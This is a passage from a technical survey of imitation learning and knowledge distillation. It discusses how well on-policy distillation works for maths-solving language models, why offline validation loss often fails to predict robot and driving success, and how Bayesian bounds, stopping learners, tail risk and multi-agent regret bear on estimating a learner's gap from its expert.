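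The choice of teacher also matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues distilled the same 1.5-billion-parameter student separately from two 7-billion-parameter teachers and tested it on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Distilling from Skywork-OR1-Math raised the student's average score from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent, while distilling from DeepSeek-R1-Distill raised it only to 27.1. Skywork also did better on an estimate of how well each teacher's scores fitted the reward.

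They also compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, using 840 AIME answers from each model. The difference in answer length alone implies a total variation distance of at least 30 per cent between the two distributions. The share of answers containing the word "wait" differed by 29 points, but accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. The worst-case bound from the second section therefore cannot guarantee a gap below 30 points for this student, because it differs from its teacher mostly in length and style.

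### Compounding or misspecification

Errors cannot compound when the horizon is 1, so the theorem proves that misspecification can favour online imitation even without compounding. It does not show how much compounding adds in real answers. Sinha and colleagues' experiments with rewritten histories show that models can become less accurate after their own mistakes, which compounding requires.

The two explanations can also work together. If the student cannot represent the expert, behaviour cloning may spread the unavoidable error from this misspecification over many answers, as in the fog example in the seventh section. The length of each answer then multiplies that error.

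An experiment could separate compounding from misspecification by holding the student and the teacher fixed and varying only the length of the answers. If compounding is the cause, the advantage of on-policy training should be small for short answers and grow with length. Misspecification alone can produce an advantage at any length. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison. Most of the evidence so far that on-policy training helps comes from students that cannot copy their teachers. Zhang and colleagues tested students that can, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and found no benefit.

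### Teachers that continue a mistake

DAgger relies on an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes. But a teacher model given a partial solution with an error in it may build on the error, because that is the most likely continuation of the text.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, looked for this effect by training on problems that the student often failed. From 8,000 maths problems, they selected 1,034 that the student solved at most three quarters of the time, and trained on 904 of them. The main student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-4B. They varied the direction of the divergence, the software and the part of the model they trained. Accuracy fell in the eight configurations they counted, even though the divergence from the teacher kept shrinking during training.

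The student had room to improve. It had trouble with 116 of 800 sampled problems, and a worked solution in the prompt raised its accuracy on those by 26.9 percentage points. The software also worked on GSM8K, where the same procedure improved a weaker student from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent over 1,319 problems.

The learner-state form of the performance difference lemma shows how a student can match its teacher more closely without performing better. Suppose that after a certain wrong step neither model ever reaches the right answer. The teacher's Q-values are then zero for every later token, so the lemma attributes the whole loss to the wrong step. Matching the teacher after that step doesn't improve the student's performance, and training the student to continue wrong solutions may do harm.

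The evidence for harm is weaker than declines in all eight configurations suggest. Much of it comes from a 30-problem test on which the untrained student's score varied from 40.0 to 46.7 per cent across runs. Three runs of one configuration changed the student's accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points. Yang and colleagues also left out a ninth configuration because they judged its result to be recovery from earlier damage. Imitating correct reference solutions had caused that damage, lowering accuracy by 11.7 points in a single run. Wrong student text therefore cannot be the only cause of the declines. The positive control used a different student and easier problems, so it does not isolate the cause either.

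*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies that found related failures. In one, the teacher's guidance became less useful as the student's text grew longer. In another, a mismatched teacher gave wrong answers higher average grades than right ones.

Their own theory concerns students with several teachers. Forward KL gives the student the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, and reverse KL gives it their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.75 and the geometric mean is 0.91, so reverse KL stays closer to the confident teacher. But if one teacher gives the right answer 0.9 and the other gives it 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.45 and the geometric mean is only 0.03, so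 under reverse KL a single badly mistaken teacher can bring the right answer's probability close to zero.

### Errors that the teacher passes on

A teacher can also make mistakes that the student would almost never make. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers from four model families to end an eight-item list one item early in about a fifth of their answers. Before distillation, the students made this mistake in at most one answer out of 808.

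After 42 training steps on the students' own texts, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05. The reason is that the expected reverse-KL update for a token is proportional to the probability that the student already gives it. For a two-way choice where the teacher errs with probability q and the student with probability p, the pushes towards the error are proportional to

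- reverse KL: p(1 − p) [ log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)) ]
- forward KL: q − p

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the forward-KL update is about fifty times as large as the reverse-KL update. Li and colleagues confirmed that this difference in size matters. They enlarged the reverse-KL update to the size of the forward-KL update, only at the point of the error, and the student then picked up the error in both pairs of models they tried.

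Reverse KL delays such errors but does not prevent them. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the error. Students that already made the error before training, even in as few as 0.11 per cent of their answers, reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. A standard test that always takes the most likely token can miss the error, so Li and colleagues recommend checking sampled answers as well.

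### States the student never reaches

The factor p slows the transfer of useful habits as well as bad ones. If a good solution begins with a step that the student almost never takes, the teacher seldom gets to comment on what should follow. *CoRD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem. Before training, students were 1.5 to 2.4 times as far from the teacher, in reverse KL, on texts steered by the teacher as on texts they wrote themselves. After 40 steps of on-policy distillation, a student with 4 billion parameters had closed only 15.0 per cent of the gap on the teacher-steered texts.

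CoRD keeps the loss and changes only who writes the training text. It draws each token from a compromise between the two models,

q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^(1−α) π_E(a | s)^α

where α = 0 gives ordinary on-policy distillation and α = 1 gives text that follows the teacher's distribution exactly. The student proposes a token, and the sampler keeps it with probability min(1, q/π). Otherwise it substitutes a token that the student underrates relative to q.

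Suppose the student π gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With α = 0.5, the compromise q gives each token 0.5. The sampler always keeps the second token when the student proposes it but keeps the first only 62.5 per cent of the time, so it intervenes in 30 per cent of cases. This rate equals the total variation distance between π and q, which is the lowest rate possible for a sampler that follows q exactly. Interventions become rarer as the student approaches the teacher, so no schedule is needed to reduce them.

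With α = 0.6, the 4-billion-parameter student closed 21.7 per cent of the gap on the teacher's texts in 40 steps. In a longer run, it improved more in 16 steps than it did in 80 steps of ordinary on-policy distillation. Chen and colleagues also intervened at random positions, much as a DAgger learner sometimes hands over to the expert. This closed only 14.2 per cent of the gap, so the benefit depends on intervening where the models disagree.

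The gains in accuracy were smaller but consistent. Across six students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, CoRD raised the average share of correct answers on five maths benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points over on-policy distillation, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Doubling the number of steps for ordinary distillation did not help the one student tested. However, CoRD needs the teacher's probabilities while the text is being written, which is slower than grading a finished answer.

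One of their comparisons bears on the case for training on student-written text. With α = 1, every training state came from the teacher's distribution, as in offline imitation, though the student was still trained on the teacher's full probabilities at each position. The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 22.6 per cent correct, against 20.7 per cent after ordinary on-policy distillation. If compounding were the main problem, training only on the teacher's states should have done worse. But this was a single student, and its training texts were at most 320 tokens long, so errors had little chance to compound.

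## How can the gap be estimated in practice?

Almost every experiment in the earlier sections measured the value gap with a reward that the researchers had and the learner did not. The simulated robots came with a benchmark score and the maths problems with an answer key. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), reward-based measures are the most common ones in the field. One version rescales the reward so that a policy acting at random scores 0 and the expert scores 1:

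performance = [ J(π) − J(random) ] / [ J(π_E) − J(random) ]

The late-turning driver has a value of 94, and the expert has a value of 100. The late-turning driver's score is 0.94 if a random driver has a value of 0, but only 0.4 if a random driver has a value of 90.

A team that chose imitation because it could not write down a reward has no reward with which to score the learner. Boborzi and Straehle (2022) point out in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* that the team also cannot use the reward to choose its best model, which can lead to poor performance in the real world.

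People can often recognise success even if they cannot define a reward for each step, so they can let the learner act by itself many times and count the successes. Each of these trial runs, called rollouts, can take minutes on a real robot. Ten rollouts leave a standard error of up to 16 percentage points in the estimated success rate, and a hundred rollouts reduce this to at most 5 points. Training also produces many checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network at different stages, and each would need its own rollouts.

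### Loss on recordings the learner has not seen

The easiest substitute for measuring the gap is to compute the learner's loss on expert recordings held out of training. A low loss does not guarantee a small gap (see the first section), but the loss could be useful even if it is only loosely related to the gap.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured that relationship in a driving simulator. They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images and tested each one at 11 points during training. Among the half with the lowest squared steering error, the correlation between low error and successful trips in an unfamiliar town was only 0.39. Two of the networks had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large mistake in a turn, but the mistake was too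 brief to raise its average error much.

Changing the validation data helped more than changing the formula. Side cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right record roughly the view from a car that has turned off course. Including their images raised the correlation to 0.77, and adding noise to the expert's steering raised it to 0.54. This fits the theory, since both changes bring the validation states closer to those an imperfect learner reaches.

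With ordinary validation data, Codevilla and colleagues got correlations of about 0.65 by counting only errors above a threshold. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 driving models on harder simulated routes, averaging 1.5 kilometres, and scored them on both progress and traffic violations. The two threshold measures correlated less well with this score, at 0.22 and 0.56. Aich and colleagues gave more weight to errors where the model was uncertain, which they judged by how much its predictions varied when they switched off random parts of the network. This raised the correlation to 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. On a remote-controlled car outdoors, however, unweighted action error predicted the driving score better.

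For robot arms, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can give a policy that almost always fails. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, ran every checkpoint in simulation and compared that checkpoint with the one that succeeded most often. When the task was to place a square nut on a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7 per cent of the time and the one with the lowest loss 2.7 per cent. When one arm had to pass a hammer to another, the rates were 64.0 and 0.7 per cent. The loss was lowest early in training and then rose, while the success rate kept improving. These runs held out 30 per cent of the recordings instead of the usual 10, so a shortage of validation data is unlikely to explain the poor choices.

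*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) found the same pattern in a robot that plays chess. With 100 demonstrations, the loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, but the robot's success rate at that point was zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10 per cent.

Part of the reason is how some networks generate actions. The training loss of a diffusion policy measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted action at every level of noise. After long training on a few recordings, the network pulls every input towards actions it has memorised, so it gets worse at repairing unfamiliar ones. The final action, produced by the whole sequence of repairs, can still improve. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured both the loss and the error of the final actions in diffusion policies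 and in SmolVLA, a similar pretrained policy. The loss on held-out data rose two- to five-fold during training, while the error of the final actions stayed about level or fell by up to 29 per cent. This does not explain the results of Mandlekar and colleagues, whose networks did not use a denoising loss.

A policy can get better at a task even when the error of its final action doesn't fall. In *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), giving a policy more computing steps for each action raised its success rate at hanging up a tool without lowering its validation loss.

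### The arm that never moved

Cowling trained four types of policy to pick up a green ball with a low-cost robot arm and drop it in a basket, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations. Cowling then compared the action error of 82 trained networks with their success in 930 rollouts on the real arm.

Within each type, networks with a lower error succeeded more often, but only because both error and success improved with more demonstrations. Among networks trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would do better. Across types, networks with a lower error tended to succeed less often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with more success. The diffusion policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. The relationship reversed across types partly because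 Cowling measured the error over a different number of future steps for each type.

In 96 per cent of the diffusion policy's rollouts, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, since the demonstrator always moves eventually, and they begin with a short wait during which staying still is correct. An average held-out demonstration has about 535 frames. A learner that matches the demonstrator on every frame except the one where the arm first moves has a per-step error of 1/535, or about 0.002, but it never picks up the ball. The standard bound R × H × ε allows for this, because with R = 1 it equals 1 × 535 × 1/535 = 1.

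Cowling then removed the waiting frames from the training data, and success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. The held-out error did not predict this improvement. SmolVLA stayed still in 47 per cent of its rollouts, but once the arm had moved, action error predicted performance well (rank correlation −0.81). The study covers only one task and one arm, and the room was darker than when Cowling recorded the demonstrations. In brighter light, the diffusion policy started moving the arm in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same networks in dim light.

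### Counting the errors that matter

The performance difference lemma weights each disagreement by the value it loses. Several recent measures approximate those unknown weights.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to mark the parts of each recording where precision matters, such as a grasp, and computes the error only there. For five policies that differed only in their amount of training data, ordinary error ranked them almost backwards, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and performance. Error on the critical parts had a correlation of −0.70 and was lowest for the best policy.

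Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, take later consequences into account as well. Their method gives each predicted action a score p between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if the action differs from the recorded one by no more than successful recordings typically differ from one another in similar states, and lower if it differs by more. For a recording of T steps, the total is

S = (1/T) Σ_t p_1 p_2 … p_t

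A low score therefore reduces the contribution of every later step. In a five-step recording with one score of 0.2 and four of 1, S is 0.2 if the bad action comes first and 0.84 if it comes last. The ordinary average is 0.84 in both cases. This resembles the fourth section's example in which one mistake loses all the remaining reward, except that here a mild deviation loses only part of it.

Kim and colleagues tested RACE's score by disturbing a trained policy in two ways that changed its average error by the same amount. Small disturbances throughout the task reduced success by 4 percentage points, while larger ones as the robot aligned a lid with a box reduced it by 40 points. The score fell by 1.4 per cent in the first test and by 52.7 per cent in the second.

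The table gives correlations with performance in rollouts, signed so that 1 means perfect agreement. The driving studies use ordinary correlations and the robot studies use rank correlations, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Study | Learners compared | Usual measure | Improved measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Driving networks at several stages of training | 0.39 | 0.77 |
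| Aich and colleagues | 82 driving models | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Huang and colleagues | 27 simulated robot policies | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Kim and colleagues | 12 checkpoints per training run, eight simulated tasks | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The improved measures may work less well on new tasks. Kim and colleagues adjusted RACE's settings for each task, and using the same settings everywhere lowered its average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69. They also acknowledge that variation among successful recordings does not show whether a given learner would recover from an error. RACE ranks checkpoints without estimating how often they succeed, so it can help a team choose which to test but does not measure the gap.

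### A probability for each reward

Estimating the size of the gap requires some assumption about the reward. The second section took the worst case over a class of candidate rewards, which is often far too pessimistic. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead weight the candidates by how well they explain the demonstrations. Their method has four steps:

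1. Choose a prior probability for each reward in a class, and a model of how likely the expert is to take each action under a given reward. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward given the demonstrations.
2. Draw many rewards at random from the posterior.
3. For each one, compute how much less the learner earns than the best possible policy for that reward.
4. Sort these losses and take a high quantile, such as the value that 95 per cent of them do not exceed.

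The third step requires a known transition rule or a simulator, as well as a new optimal policy for every sampled reward. It measures the loss against the optimal policy, so the result equals the value gap only if the expert is optimal. To bound the gap for any expert, one can subtract the learner's value from the expert's estimated value under each sampled reward.

In the second section's ten-step drive, the learner's gap was 1 if only the lane mattered, −2 if only speed mattered, and 2 if the passenger cared only about avoiding speed. Suppose the posterior gives these three rewards probabilities of 80, 17 and 3 per cent. The worst-case gap is 2, but the 95 per cent quantile is 1, because the chance of a larger gap is only 3 per cent.

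A quantile estimated from a limited number of samples can be too low, so the method adds a margin. Out of 100 sampled gaps, the number below the true 95 per cent quantile follows a binomial distribution with an average of at most 95. The probability that this number is at most 98 is at least 96 per cent, so the 99th smallest gap is an upper bound on the quantile at the 95 per cent confidence level. In the example, that bound will usually be 2, because about three of the 100 samples will have a gap of 2. With 1,000 samples, the margin is proportionally smaller and the bound will usually be 1.

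*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to decide which demonstrations to request next. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) normalises the loss so that the scale of the reward does not matter, then uses the bound to judge whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations. The bound was correct in almost all of the paper's test tasks.

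The confidence level holds only if the true reward belongs to the assumed class and the expert chooses actions roughly as the model assumes. The bound can be zero for a learner that endangers cyclists if no candidate reward depends on cyclists, as with the worst-case bound in the second section. More samples would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise, and more demonstrations can't give probability to a reward that the prior leaves out.

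### Learners that stop

A learner can avoid some of this uncertainty by stopping when it can no longer work out what to do from its demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this for tasks where the transition rule changes between training and use. The learner has complete demonstrations from the training environment, but only the expert's states, not its actions, from the new one. For example, a car maker might have full records from its own fleet but only dashcam footage from another city.

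The learner should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it should perform almost as well as the expert until it stops. For deterministic policies, the SeqRejectron algorithm keeps every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions and chooses one of them to act. It selects a small committee from the others it kept, and the learner stops as soon as any member would act differently from the chosen policy.

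In the third section's example, suppose ice in the new city pushes even the expert onto the shoulder. Demonstrations on dry roads fit both a policy that returns to the road and one that stays on the shoulder. If one policy drives the car and the other is on the committee, the car will stop when it reaches the shoulder, because the two policies disagree there. A committee of all the remaining candidates could stop the car too often, so SeqRejectron uses the expert's states in the new environment to find a few that suffice. Goel and colleagues prove that the number needed does not depend on the horizon or the number of candidates.

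With n recordings from each environment, the stopping rate in training and the extra cost in the new environment (as a share of the largest possible cost) are both at most of order √(log|Π|/n) with high probability. The constants are large, so with 1,000 candidate policies and 95 per cent confidence, keeping both below 0.1 takes about a million recordings from each environment. If the environment stays the same, behaviour cloning needs only about 100 demonstrations for a gap that small, by the fifth section's bound for a deterministic expert.

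A simplified version needed far less data in experiments. The learner had 30 demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks and handed control to the expert whenever it stopped. This removed between 51 and 99.8 per cent of the learner's shortfall in the new environment, while the learner handed over in at most 6.2 per cent of training-environment episodes. Much of this improvement came from the expert, since a learner that recognised the new environment and handed over at once would remove the whole shortfall. The theory does not limit how often the learner stops in the new environment. In four of the five tasks, a randomly chosen committee did about as well as the one chosen by SeqRejectron. When a single shove disturbed a walking robot at the start, the method brought no improvement, because the later states looked like those in training.

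### What an average hides

Even an exact value gap measures only the learner's average loss relative to the expert. Suppose an expert driver earns 100 on every drive. One learner always earns 99, while another earns 100 on 99 drives out of 100 and crashes on the other, earning nothing. Both have a value gap of 1. A measure of tail risk distinguishes them. For example, the average loss over the worst 1 per cent of drives is 1 for the first learner and 100 for the second.

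Brown and Niekum's quantile accounts for uncertainty about which reward is true, but the loss under each sampled reward is still an average over episodes.

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. Aich and colleagues note that real driving data are almost entirely uneventful, so a learner can have a low average loss and still perform poorly in near-collisions. Rollouts can miss rare failures too, because after n drives without a crash, a crash rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible at the 95 per cent level. If an expert crashes once in 100,000 drives, a tester would need about 300,000 drives without a crash to show that the learner crashes no more often.

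### When other people react

The value gap also treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) distinguishes it from a regret gap, which accounts for what the people involved could gain by changing their behaviour. The value gap can be zero even when the regret gap is large.

Suppose an expert traffic controller directs drivers along a main road, which takes 30 minutes. A side street could be quicker, but the controller would use a red light to hold any car that took it, making the trip 35 minutes. The drivers know this, so nobody takes the side street. A learner copies everything the expert does on the main road, but it has never seen a car on the side street and leaves the lights there green.

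While everyone stays on the main road, the learner's results are identical to the expert's and the value gap is zero. But under the learner, any driver who tries the side street now arrives in 10 minutes and saves 20, whereas no driver could gain by leaving the main road under the expert. Once many drivers discover this, the side street may jam, and the value gap measured while they all followed directions will no longer reflect how well the learner controls traffic.
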